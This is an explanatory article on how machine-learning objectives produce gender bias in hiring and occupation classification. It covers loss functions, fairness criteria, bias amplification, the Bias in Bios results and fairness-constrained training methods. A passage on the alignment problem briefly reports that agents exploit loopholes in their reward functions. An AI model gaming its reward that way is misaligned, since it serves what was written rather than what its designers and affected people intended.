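# How Machine Learning Objectives Produce Gender Bias, and How to Specify Them Better

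## What is an objective function, and what can it leave out?

An objective function is the quantity that engineers train or run a machine learning system to maximise or minimise. A spam filter minimises mistakes on labelled emails, and a video site's recommender may maximise minutes watched. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the objective barely improves any further. Anything the objective leaves out therefore shapes the finished model only by accident.

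Most objectives contain no term for gender, so a system can score very well on its objective while its errors, or the jobs and attention it distributes, are divided unevenly between women and men. An objective is misspecified when its best solution differs from what the designers or the people affected wanted.

### From an employer's aim to a hiring decision

The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes a toy hiring problem in which an employer wants good employees. A computer can't maximise "good employee", so somebody has to pick a recorded outcome to stand in for it, such as the average performance review score after two years at the company. That outcome is called the target variable, written Y. The inputs, or features, written X, are an applicant's college grade average and interview score. The training data come from past employees, so the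 model learns only from people the employer chose to hire.

The model is a function f that turns features into a prediction, and a loss function ℓ puts a price on each wrong prediction. Under squared loss, predicting 3.5 for somebody who earned a 4.0 costs (3.5 − 4.0)² = 0.25, and a miss twice as large costs four times as much. The training objective is the average loss over the n people in the data:

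L(f) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

*The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) notes that some writers use "loss" only for one person's error and call the average the "cost function". Whatever the average is called, it gives each person's error the same weight, 1/n, and its formula doesn't include gender.

The employer still has to turn predictions into hiring decisions. Suppose the target is simplified to yes or no, with Y = 1 for people who turn out to be good performers and Y = 0 for the rest. The model produces a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that Y = 1, and the employer hires everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. The textbook's chapter *Classification* gives 1/2 as the best threshold when a bad hire and a missed good worker cost the same. More generally, if a bad hire costs a and a missed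 good worker costs b, hiring someone with score p has an expected cost of (1 − p)·a and rejecting them has an expected cost of p·b, so hiring is cheaper when p > a/(a + b). An employer who thinks a bad hire costs three times as much as a missed good worker should set the threshold at 3/4.

Both of those costs fall on the employer. A rejected applicant's loss is counted only if someone adds it to the calculation. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) similarly observe that loan applicants worry about undeserved refusals, while lenders worry about borrowers who fail to repay.

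In the toy example, the applicants belong to two groups, and group membership is not among the features. The model still selects one group more often because the other group has lower performance ratings in the training data. Managers may have discriminated against that group, or the workplace may have been less welcoming to it. Unequal schooling may have put that group at a disadvantage before anyone applied, or the groups may really differ. Barocas and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from these data how much each factor contributes.

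### When the output is a ranking

Many hiring tools never accept or reject anyone. They sort candidates for a recruiter, who reads from the top. The objective then has to score a whole ordering, and a common form is a weighted sum over positions:

U = v₁·rel₁ + v₂·rel₂ + … + vₖ·relₖ

Here rel₁ is the estimated relevance of the candidate in first place, and v₁ is a weight for the attention that first place receives. Lower places have smaller weights. A candidate's exposure is the attention they can expect from their position. Once the system has sorted the candidates, the gaps between their scores no longer matter. Scores of 0.81 and 0.80 produce the same order as scores of 0.9 and 0.2. Places are also limited, so moving one candidate up moves another down.

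As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) observe in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, rankings of videos, articles and posts often optimise engagement, which companies compute from user behaviour. Behaviour such as clicking can be hard to interpret. A user may click on the first search result because it seems the most relevant or because it comes first. Barocas and colleagues use this example to show how a system's own actions distort the feedback that engineers use to refine it.

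### Four faults

Objectives can go wrong in different places, and a fix for one fault can fail to correct another. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with an imaginary medical researcher and her co-worker. The researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men, so she adds records of more women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her co-worker trains a model on résumés and human ratings to find suitable lab technicians, and it rates few women as suitable. He also adds more women to the data, but the results don't change because the new résumés come with the same kind of human ratings as the old ones.

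The co-worker's target, human ratings, is a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity used in place of one that nobody can measure directly. These ratings differ for equally qualified women and men, and a model that minimised the loss perfectly would reproduce them, including the prejudice. Random errors do far less damage than errors that depend on the group. Given enough data, random errors leave the model's parameters where correct measurements would have put them, as Suresh and Guttag (2019) explain in an earlier version of their paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*. Medical diagnoses contain errors that depend on the group. Doctors more often misdiagnose women, or fail to diagnose them, in conditions where self-reported pain is a symptom, so "diagnosed with the condition" understates how many women have it.

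Barocas and colleagues warn against confusing a bad target with a bad goal. If a firm wants staff who never take parental leave, "days absent" serves that goal well. The objection is to the goal itself, so improving the target would not address it.

The heart attack model had a different fault, which was that its average error rate hid a higher rate for women. The data included few women with heart attacks, so errors on them had little effect on the total. For example, if a model is tested on 900 men and 100 women and has error rates of 5 and 20 percent respectively, it makes 45 mistakes about men and 20 about women. Its overall error rate is 6.5 percent, which looks respectable to anyone who sees only that figure. More data on women can help, but it will not always be enough. The features may relate to the outcome differently in women and men, and a single simple model then has to lose accuracy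 for one or both groups. Champion (2025), in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, concludes more generally that scores optimal for a whole population may not be optimal for its subgroups.

Even when the target is sound and the model fits both groups, the objective may omit a requirement that an employer takes for granted, such as equal treatment. According to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in *Law Informs Code* (2022), when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, optimisation will often drive the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

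Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled a person who values several attributes of the world, all drawing on the same limited resources, and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. They proved that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, so the optimisation would not yet have converged. Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. An objective that includes only revenue and engagement quality raises those two to about 7.1 each and lowers the other two to their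 minimum, here zero, so the total drops to about 14.1.

Hiring fits this model only loosely, because equal treatment is not a resource that a system must use up to gain accuracy, and a gap between women and men may stay small by luck. A weaker point still applies. An objective that does not require equal treatment does not reward the search for keeping the gap small.

Deleting the gender column does not supply the missing requirement. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls this approach ineffective because other features can reveal what the deleted column contained. *Classification* gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small statistical correlation with being female in the United States. One such feature is nearly useless for predicting gender, but a browsing history with many of them can predict it much better.

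The remaining fault arises after training, when people use a system for a purpose its objective did not describe. Suresh and Guttag call this deployment bias. Their example is a risk assessment tool built to predict whether a person will commit a future crime, which courts may then use to help decide the length of a sentence. An employer does something similar by using a model of performance reviews to set starting pay. Even an accurate prediction can lead to a flawed decision, as *Against Predictive Optimization* argues, and the decision can change the outcome. For example, setting a higher bail because a defendant is predicted to reoffend can make reoffending more likely. In hiring, a model may correctly predict that a woman would do poorly at a hostile workplace, but that is a poor reason to reject her if the employer could change the workplace.

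Gender bias of this kind is a case of the general alignment problem, in which a system optimises what its designers wrote rather than what they meant. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that this happens because training needs an explicit mathematical function, while human preferences, including the wish for a fair system, are vague, depend on context and leave edge cases open. The resulting gap is usually called outer misalignment. Many of the known examples involve agents that exploit loopholes in their reward functions, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the typical result as unintended but benign. A hiring model can do harm just by fitting its target well, without exploiting any loophole.

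### Gender, sex and four fairness criteria

To write down a gender fairness requirement, we need a variable for gender. This variable is the protected attribute, usually written A, a characteristic on which law or ethics forbids certain unequal treatment. "Gender" here means the social category, which covers how people identify and how others treat them. "Sex" means the category on a birth certificate or in a statute, and is used here only where a law or dataset uses it. Datasets seldom distinguish the two, and most record only two values under either name. The US census data in *Classification*, for example, are coded "Male" and "Female". A measured gap between women and men is therefore a gap between people recorded as women and people recorded as men, and non-binary people are either left out or counted in the wrong group. The same chapter warns that overly coarse categories can themselves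 cause harm.

Suppose 100 women and 200 men apply for jobs, and 40 of the women and 100 of the men would perform well if hired. Ŷ = 1 means the system recommends hiring an applicant, R is the applicant's score from the system, and w and m stand for women and men.

Demographic parity requires the same selection rate for both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = w) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = m)

At a rate of 30 percent, the employer hires 30 women and 60 men, whatever their qualifications.

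Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate, the share of truly qualified people whom the system accepts:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = w) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = m)

At 60 percent, the employer hires 24 of the 40 qualified women and 60 of the 100 qualified men.

Equalised odds adds a matching condition for the unqualified, so that the equation holds for both values of Y:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = w) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = m), for y = 0 and y = 1

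If the system also wrongly accepts 10 percent of the unqualified people in each group, it accepts 6 of the 60 unqualified women and 10 of the 100 unqualified men.

Calibration by group requires a score to mean the same thing for everyone:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = w) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = m) = r, for every score r

Among applicants who score 0.7, 70 percent of the women and 70 percent of the men turn out to be good performers.

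The equalised-odds employer has hired 30 percent of the women and 35 percent of the men, which violates demographic parity. The criteria generally conflict when the groups differ in their share of good performers. Hardt and colleagues, who proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds, see it as an advantage that a perfect predictor always satisfies both. That predictor would violate demographic parity here, because it would hire 40 percent of the women and 50 percent of the men.

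That argument depends heavily on the accuracy of Y. If biased managers wrote the reviews, then 40 is the wrong number of qualified women, and a system can satisfy equal opportunity exactly while passing over women the managers underrated. *Classification* concedes this and adds that the same objection applies to any supervised learning on such a target. It suggests that where people cannot agree on an adequate target, it may be right to stop using the method until they can.

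Ordinary training often produces a model that is calibrated by group without any extra term in the objective, provided the model can detect group membership from the features. But when women and men have different recorded success rates, even the best possible predictor will generally have different error rates for them.

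## How does minimising average error disadvantage women?

The most accurate hiring rule can reject nearly half of the qualified women even when women and men are equally qualified and every record is correct. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply for jobs, and 65 percent of each group would perform well. The only feature available to the employer's system is whether an applicant has a career gap.

| Applicants | Number | Qualified | Share qualified |
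|---|---|---|---|
| Men without a gap | 700 | 500 | 71% |
| Men with a gap | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Women without a gap | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Women with a gap | 100 | 60 | 60% |

In this invented example, a gap is strong evidence that a man is unqualified but only weak evidence that a woman is, perhaps because most of the women with gaps took time off to raise children. A rule that ignores gender has to treat all 200 people with a gap alike. Only 80 of them are qualified, so rejecting them all produces 80 mistakes, while accepting them all would produce 120. The rule that makes the fewest mistakes therefore rejects them and accepts the 800 people without a gap, of whom 570 are qualified. It makes 690 correct decisions out of 1,000, and no other gender-blind rule does better, but it accepts only 70 of the 130 qualified women, compared with 500 of the 520 qualified men.

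For the women alone, accepting those with a gap would have been the better choice, with 60 right decisions and 40 wrong ones. When the men are included, rejecting everyone with a gap produces fewer errors overall. Average error gives each person equal weight, so at these rates the best gender-blind rule would change only if women with a gap outnumbered men with a gap by more than three to one.

A rule that may use gender can accept all the women and reject only the men with a gap.

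| Rule | Accuracy | True positive rate, men | True positive rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone with a gap | 69% | 96% | 54% |
| Reject only men with a gap | 71% | 96% | 100% |
| Accept everyone | 65% | 100% | 100% |

Hiding gender from a system does not make its objective fair. In this example, it removed the only information that would have kept the system from misinterpreting women's career gaps, but kept a feature that is four times as common among women.

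Revealing gender also has drawbacks. The gender-aware rule accepts all 70 unqualified women but only 200 of the 280 unqualified men, so it fails equalised odds, and it rejects a man whose file is identical to one from a woman it accepts. It may also be unlawful. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, note that regulators have dismissed many fairness techniques because of legal limits on using protected attributes in decisions. Accepting everyone is gender-blind and gives both groups the same true positive rate, but an accuracy objective ranks it last of the three rules.

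### How a tendency becomes a rule

Minimising errors can also exaggerate a pattern in the data. Suppose a system labels the gender of people cooking in photographs, and 70 percent of the cooks in its training photographs are women. When a person is too blurred to make out, the system makes the fewest errors by always guessing "woman", which is right 70 percent of the time. Guessing "woman" at random in 70 percent of cases would preserve the proportion in the data, but it would be right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The accuracy objective therefore raises the share of women from 70 percent in the data to 100 percent in the predictions for blurred photographs. Researchers call this bias amplification, meaning that the disparity in a model's predictions is larger than in its training data.

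Most photographs contain some evidence, but it has to be fairly strong to overcome the majority answer. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) analyses a case where three quarters of the examples belong to one class and the two classes' averages are half a standard deviation apart. The most accurate classifier then predicts the majority class almost every time. In a real dataset on drug consumption, 78 percent of the examples had the majority label, but a standard classifier gave that label to about 90 percent. Removing this kind of amplification always reduces accuracy.

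Leino and colleagues also found that some over-prediction is avoidable. When data are scarce, gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's parameters, gives too much weight to slightly informative clues. If most of those clues point to one class, the model over-predicts it, even when the two classes are equally common. Removing such clues from a network that labelled faces "attractive" eliminated 95 percent of the over-prediction without reducing accuracy.

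The best-known measurements for gender come from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017). *Men Also Like Shopping* used about 60,000 images covering 212 activities from imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with an activity and the person doing it. Women were 67 percent of the people cooking in the training images and 84 percent in the model's predictions for new images. Across activities with a gender imbalance, the imbalance grew by an average of 5.0 percentage points. For 66 kinds of object in another collection, MS-COCO, it grew by an average of 3.6 points.

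Strong associations grew the most. Where one gender made up at least 70 percent of the training examples, the average increase was 7.2 points for activities and 8.1 for objects. For example, men were 88 percent of the people tuning something in the training images and 100 percent in the predictions. But amplification appeared in only 46 percent of the activities and 66 percent of the objects.

These averages depend on a debatable measure. Wang and Russakovsky (2021) argue in *Directional Bias Amplification* that it ignores how common each gender is in the data overall and mixes different kinds of amplification. About 71 percent of the people in the MS-COCO images used for this research are men. The measure counts an object that appears with men 60 percent of the time as male-leaning, even though it appears with women more often than their share of the data would predict. The measure also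 doesn't distinguish between systems that predict a person's gender from an activity and systems that predict an activity from a person's gender. Employers mostly need to worry about the second kind.

Zero amplification would only mean that a system's predictions are as skewed as its data, which would not make the system fair. For the same reason, *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), which compares a language model's stories with US employment figures, treats those figures as a reference point, not a target.

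### Bias in Bios

Recruiting software has to infer a person's occupation from text about them. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, tested how well ordinary classifiers do this for women and men. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. They found 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. They deleted each biography's opening sentence, which named the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. They took each person's gender from pronouns, so the dataset has only two genders.

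The researchers used 65 percent of the biographies for training, 10 percent for tuning and 25 percent for testing. They tried three ways of turning text into numbers: a list of the words present, an average of word embeddings (numerical summaries of how each word is used), and a neural network that read the words in order. For each occupation, they subtracted the men's true positive rate from the women's. The higher the proportion of women in an occupation, the better the classifiers recognised its women relative to its men, and the correlation was strong.

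| Text representation | Correlation of gap with women's share, gender words included | Correlation, gender words removed | Predictions that changed when gender words were swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words present | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Averaged embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

When a classifier recognises women less often than men, women's share of the shortlist falls. Women were 14.6 percent of the surgeons in the test data. The word-list classifier recognised 71 percent of the male surgeons and 54.5 percent of the female ones, so women were only 11.6 percent of the surgeons it correctly identified. If a second classifier with the same rates screened that shortlist, it would again multiply the ratio of women to men by 54.5/71, or about 0.77, and women's share would drop to about 9 percent. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten such rounds,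 letting the gap in recognition rates widen as the minority shrank, and the imbalances kept growing.

The swapping test shows that the classifiers were using gender directly. The researchers removed first names, changed "she" to "he" and so on, and left the rest of each biography alone. The word-list classifier had mislabelled some female surgeons as physicians or professors, and after the swap it labelled them correctly. An objective that rewards accuracy encourages a model to use gender in this way. If few surgeons are women, "she" is evidence against "surgeon", and a model that uses this evidence makes fewer mistakes in total.

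De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" before training. The gaps shrank, and overall accuracy stayed roughly the same. But large gaps remained in some occupations, and the correlations with women's share were still above 0.7.

The scrubbed biographies still revealed gender. On a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each of 21 occupations, a neural network correctly predicted the subject's gender from the scrubbed text 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Words such as "women", "husband" and "mother" were among the strongest predictors, and the occupation classifier's attention to "women" increased once the pronouns were removed. Too many words correlated with gender for it to be feasible to delete them all.

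Removing gender therefore helped women in the biographies example, where the model had used it to apply a stereotype, but hurt them in the career-gap example, where it had corrected a misinterpretation of another feature. An employer can't tell which is happening without comparing error rates for women and men, which requires recording gender for testing even if the model never receives it.

The correlations measure how consistently the gaps follow an occupation's gender make-up, not their size. Some of the gaps that remained after scrubbing may also reflect differences in how women and men describe themselves, or in their specialities within a profession.

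### Does the pattern survive in newer models?

The classifiers of 2019 are out of date, and researchers now give the same biographies to large language models. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) ran over 12 million prompts through four open models with up to about 8 billion parameters. It kept each biography fixed and inserted different first names from a list of 470. For occupations dominated by one gender, the models had higher true positive rates when the name matched the dominant gender. Because only the name changed, differences in how women and men write can't explain this result.

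*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports a test of Llama-3.1, an open model from Meta, on a smaller version of the dataset. The model classified 76 percent of the women and 69 percent of the men correctly overall, but within occupations the typical gap in true positive rates between women and men was 28.5 points. This figure is a root mean square, so gaps in opposite directions do not cancel, and small samples in rare occupations may have inflated it. Four existing debiasing methods left the gap between 25.9 and 30.4 points, although the paper's own method did better.

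A larger comparison from October 2026, *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, covers 16 open models on 30,000 of the biographies. It measures how much the mix of predicted occupations differs between women and men. Even a perfect classifier would have a gap, because the women and men in the data hold different jobs. More accurate models did not reliably have smaller gaps. Qwen2.5-0.5B was right 47 percent of the time and had a gap of 28 percent, while SmolLM2-1.7B was right 29 percent of the time and had a gap of 13 percent. SmolLM2-360M was even less accurate and had a gap of 24 percent.

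When models invent people instead of classifying them, the results can skew towards women overall. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), language models wrote stories about people in 106 occupations. Women made up more than 80 percent of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only 5. A model that only exaggerated the majority in each occupation would not produce this result.

So the link between gender and errors that De-Arteaga and colleagues found in classifiers persists in language models, at least in open models of modest size. The cause is harder to identify than it was in 2019. The classifiers learned by minimising error on the biographies themselves, but language models learn mainly by predicting text, and developers then train them further for other purposes. Minimising occupation errors therefore can't be the whole explanation.

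### Is the data to blame?

Many researchers hold that an algorithm only reflects or amplifies bias in its data. On this view, engineers should fix the data and leave the objective unchanged.

The best experimental support comes from Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*. They asked about 400 machine learning engineers to predict the mathematics scores of 20,000 people from biographical details. They randomly assigned each engineer training data with or without realistic gaps in who was sampled. Biased predictions came mostly from the biased data. Reminding engineers about bias made their predictions more accurate, but mainly by making the predictions less erratic. Everyone in the test population had taken the same standardised test, so the researchers did not have to rely on opinions about who was good at mathematics. However, they compared the effects of data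 and programmers, and did not vary the loss function.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 finding that commercial face classifiers had error rates of up to 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. It attributes the difference to training sets built from the faces that were easiest to find.

Controlled tests also support this side. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) created two artificial groups by turning some images into negatives, which let them set exactly how strongly group and label were related. They found no amplification when group and label were unrelated. In *Model Mis-specification and Algorithmic Bias*, Fu, Liang and Zhang (2021) proved for two standard kinds of model that a model with the right form and all the relevant features has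 the same average error for both groups, even if one group is much smaller or has worse outcomes.

Few real models meet that condition, and the same paper contains some of the strongest evidence for the other side. Fu and colleagues generated unbiased data and left one relevant feature out of the model. The average error over everyone was zero, but predictions were 1.01 too high for one group and 1.01 too low for the other. The missing feature could be called a data problem, but in another of their simulations the model had both features and fitted a straight line to a curved relationship. The two groups' average errors were 0.376 in opposite directions, and again cancelled out. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows that random measurement error in a feature can also produce unequal losses, even when the model has no information about group membership.

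Hall and colleagues also found that, on the same biased data, amplification depended on engineering choices. Very small models amplified bias because they relied on whatever was easiest to detect, and large ones could amplify it by using group membership to make more confident predictions. Amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the label. For example, "she" is easier to recognise than surgical training. Amplification also depended on weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small. The value that gave the highest accuracy was well below the one that gave the least amplification, so an engineer who tuned the model for accuracy alone would have accepted more bias than the data made necessary.

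Stopping training too soon can also disadvantage a minority. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) split the average loss into a majority part and a minority part. When the minority is small, its part has little influence on the direction of training, so the model first learns to fit the majority. In an image experiment with a 3 percent minority, a network that had fitted only the majority needed 469 further passes through the full data to catch up on the minority. Standard training runs last a few hundred passes, so they could easily end too soon. Women rarely make up as little as 3 percent of a whole dataset, but they can within an occupation.

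Balancing the data does not always help. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested how accurately a second model could guess a person's gender from an image classifier's outputs. They compared this with guesses from the true labels, after adding enough random errors to the labels to match the classifier's accuracy. Guesses from the outputs were more accurate by 9.9 points on MS-COCO and 20.5 on imSitu. When they discarded images until women and men appeared equally often with each label, the gaps rose to 10.4 and 21.6 points. They attribute this to unlabelled features that stayed unbalanced. If children appear more often in photographs of women, for example, a model can associate children with cooking and then over-predict cooking for women. This explanation partly supports blaming the data, since the images were still unbalanced in ways nobody had recorded.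 The balanced sets were also much smaller, which made the classifiers worse.

"Biased data" can mean data that is wrong or incomplete, for which the obvious remedy is better data. It can also mean an accurate record of an unfair world, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls historical bias and illustrates with a hiring tool at Amazon. Cleaning the data can't correct historical bias. The alternatives the paper lists include reweighting the training examples and constraining the outputs, both of which change what the system optimises.

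### Telling the causes apart

Changing either the data or the objective solves the problem in the career-gap example. Suppose the employer attracts 800 women instead of 200, with the same rates of gaps and qualifications. Then 260 of the 500 people with a gap are qualified, so the most accurate gender-blind rule accepts everyone. Alternatively, suppose the employer keeps the original 200 women but minimises the average of the two groups' error rates, so that each group counts equally. Rejecting everyone with a gap has error rates of 27.5 percent for men and 45 percent for women, an average of 36.25 percent. Accepting everyone has an error rate of 35 percent for both groups, so it is the better rule under this objective.

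Quadrupling the number of women in the data amounts to the same calculation as quadrupling the weight on each woman's errors. So if one fix works, that doesn't prove the other side was wrong about the cause. Both sides have a point in this example, and I think it is more useful to ask which change would help in a given case.

 Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to find out. They divide the difference between two groups' error rates into three parts, each with its own remedy:

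- **Variance** is error that comes from having learned from one particular sample. If retraining on different samples changes the predictions more for women than for men, collecting more examples of women should help.
- **Model bias** is error that remains because the model can't represent the true pattern. A more flexible model should reduce it.
- **Noise** is error that even the best possible model would make with the available features. Only new features can reduce it, such as the reason for a career gap.

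In the career-gap example, the gender-blind rule's error rate is 17.5 points higher for women than for men, and this difference can be split in a similar way. The best rule that uses both career gap and gender still errs on 35 percent of women and 27.5 percent of men, so 7.5 points arise because the features are less predictive for women. The other 10 points arise because the gender-blind rule has to treat women's and men's career gaps alike.

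The split is harder to measure with real data. Engineers can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data, but *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that the best possible classifier is usually unknown, so they often can't measure noise or model bias directly. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing two models on the same data. The noise is the same for both, so any change in the gap must come from the models. Engineers can also plot the gap as the training set grows. If it levels off well above zero, more examples of the same kind will not close it.

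Such tests are more informative than a general diagnosis of "biased data". Black and colleagues asked 37 students with machine learning training to diagnose harmful systems. Several teams blamed biased data and proposed collecting more comprehensive data, but did not identify what was wrong with the existing data or how the new data would correct it.

Chen and colleagues' method assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. If managers underrated women, more examples, a more flexible model and better features would all help the system reproduce the managers' ratings more closely.

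## How can fairness be written into a classifier's objective?

Suppose the employer in the career-gap example may record gender to train and test the system, but may not use it to decide on applicants. Rejecting everyone with a career gap gives an error rate of 0.31 and a true positive rate that is 0.423 higher for men than for women. Accepting everyone gives an error rate of 0.35 and equal true positive rates. A system trained only for accuracy selects the first rule because its error rate is lower. Engineers can change this by making the difference in true positive rates (the disparity) part of what the system optimises. All the methods below treat the recorded outcomes as correct. Most of them work with several fairness criteria, but this section uses equal opportunity as the example.

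### Adding a penalty

The simplest method adds the disparity to the objective, multiplied by a weight λ:

error + λ · disparity

At λ = 0.05, rejecting everyone with a career gap scores 0.31 + 0.05 × 0.423 = 0.331, which is still better than the 0.35 for accepting everyone. The two rules tie at λ = 0.04/0.423, or about 0.095, and accepting everyone scores better at any higher weight. An employer who sets λ to 0.095 is willing to make roughly one more mistake per 1,000 applicants to shrink the disparity by one percentage point.

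The employer could also compromise by accepting people with career gaps at random, with probability q. The error rate would then be 0.31 + 0.04q and the disparity 0.423 × (1 − q). Both are linear in q, so their weighted sum is lowest at q = 0 or q = 1, and no value of λ makes a compromise the single best choice. An engineer who wanted a disparity of 0.1 would find that adjusting λ only makes the disparity jump from 0.423 to 0.

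True positive rates are also hard to optimise when training a neural network. Gradient descent relies on how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the objective, but true positive rates count yes-or-no decisions, and a tiny change usually flips none of them. In *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025) note that engineers can optimise a smooth substitute instead, but that it may diverge from the measure they care about. The researchers wrote a smooth version of one such measure, the difference in accuracy between groups. They also trained a network to produce a range of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, because people may not know which trade-off they prefer until they see how each one performs.

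Jourdan, Kaninku and colleagues (2023), in *How Optimal Transport Can Tackle Gender Biases in Multi-Class Neural-Network Classifiers*, tested a smooth penalty on the biographies from *Bias in Bios*. They trained RoBERTa, a language model, to predict occupations. Two occupations with enough data had gender gaps of more than 10 points in true positive rates: surgeons, where the gap favoured men, and models, where it favoured women. For each of these occupations, they added a penalty to the average loss:

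λ · ∫₀¹ [S_w(t) − S_m(t)]² dt

Here S_w(t) is the score at percentile t among the women who hold the occupation, and S_m(t) is the same for men. The penalty is zero only if the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

Deleting gender words from the biographies had already shrunk the gap for surgeons, and the penalty shrank it further. For people who work as models, deleting the words had little effect, while the penalty nearly halved the gap. The penalty lowered accuracy slightly, though less than deleting the words did, and it increased the time for each training run from 36 hours to about 70. Some other occupations had too few people of one gender for the method to work with. There were fewer than 100 female DJs, for example.

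### Setting a limit

An engineer who knows how much disparity is tolerable can state the limit directly by minimising error subject to disparity ≤ 0.1. In the career-gap example, this means 0.423 × (1 − q) ≤ 0.1, so q, the probability that the employer accepts someone with a career gap, must be at least 0.76. The error rate is then about 0.34.

Real classifiers have far too many parameters for anyone to solve the problem this way. The usual approach is to use a Lagrange multiplier, which turns the limit into a penalty and lets the software find the weight:

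L(q, λ) = 0.31 + 0.04q + λ · [0.423(1 − q) − 0.1]

This works like a game in which one player chooses q to minimize L and the other chooses λ ≥ 0 to maximize it. The second player gains by raising λ when the disparity is above 0.1, because the bracket is then positive, and by lowering λ when the disparity is below 0.1. The game is in balance at λ ≈ 0.095, where the first player does equally well with either rule, and q ≈ 0.76, where changing λ doesn't change L.

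*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to almost any kind of classifier. The method uses λ to set a penalty for misclassifying each training example, which ordinary training software can handle. The penalty for rejecting a qualified applicant is normally 1. At λ ≈ 0.095, it becomes 1.73 for a qualified woman and 0.82 for a qualified man. The women's penalty changes more because there are 130 qualified women and 520 qualified men, so each woman has four times as much effect on her group's rate. Rejecting the 60 qualified women and 20 qualified men with career gaps now carries a total penalty of about 120 (60 × 1.73 + 20 × 0.82). Accepting the 120 unqualified people with career gaps also carries a penalty of 120, so the two rules tie.

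The software trains a classifier with these costs, checks it against the limits, raises the penalty for any limit the classifier breaches, and trains again. After many rounds, it returns a random mixture of the classifiers it has trained. The costs depend on gender, but the classifier doesn't have to use gender as an input, so the employer needs gender records only for training. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of descriptions of bias mitigation methods, explains that the version in Fairlearn, a Python package, needs only a learning algorithm that can fit data and make predictions.

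A random mixture may be hard to defend to applicants, because two people with identical files can get different answers. Agarwal and colleagues also describe a search over penalty weights that returns a single classifier, though that classifier may be less accurate or slightly exceed the limit. In the career-gap example, this search could return only one of the two original rules. The method also can't enforce calibration, because calibration is measured among the people who receive a given score, and that set of people changes whenever the classifier does.

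### Training against an adversary

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train a second model, the adversary, to predict gender from the first model's output, and adjust the first model to make that prediction harder. For equal opportunity, they train the adversary only on qualified people. In the career-gap example, 520 of the 650 qualified applicants are men, so always predicting "man" is correct 80 percent of the time. If the system rejects everyone with a career gap, the adversary can predict "man" for each accepted applicant and "woman" for each rejected one. It then correctly classifies 500 accepted men and 60 rejected women, or 86 percent of the total. If the system accepts everyone, the adversary can't infer gender from the decisions, and its accuracy falls back to 80 percent.

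At each training step, the software moves the first model's parameters in the direction opposite to:

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A

L_P is the first model's prediction loss, L_A is the adversary's loss, and ∇ denotes a loss's gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. The first term alone would give ordinary training. The second removes the part of that update lying along the adversary's gradient, so that better predictions don't also help the adversary. The third raises the adversary's loss, and α sets how strongly.

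Zhang and colleagues used this method to impose equalised odds on a model that uses US census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The records include each person's sex.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners correctly identified | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| Lower earners wrongly labelled high | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

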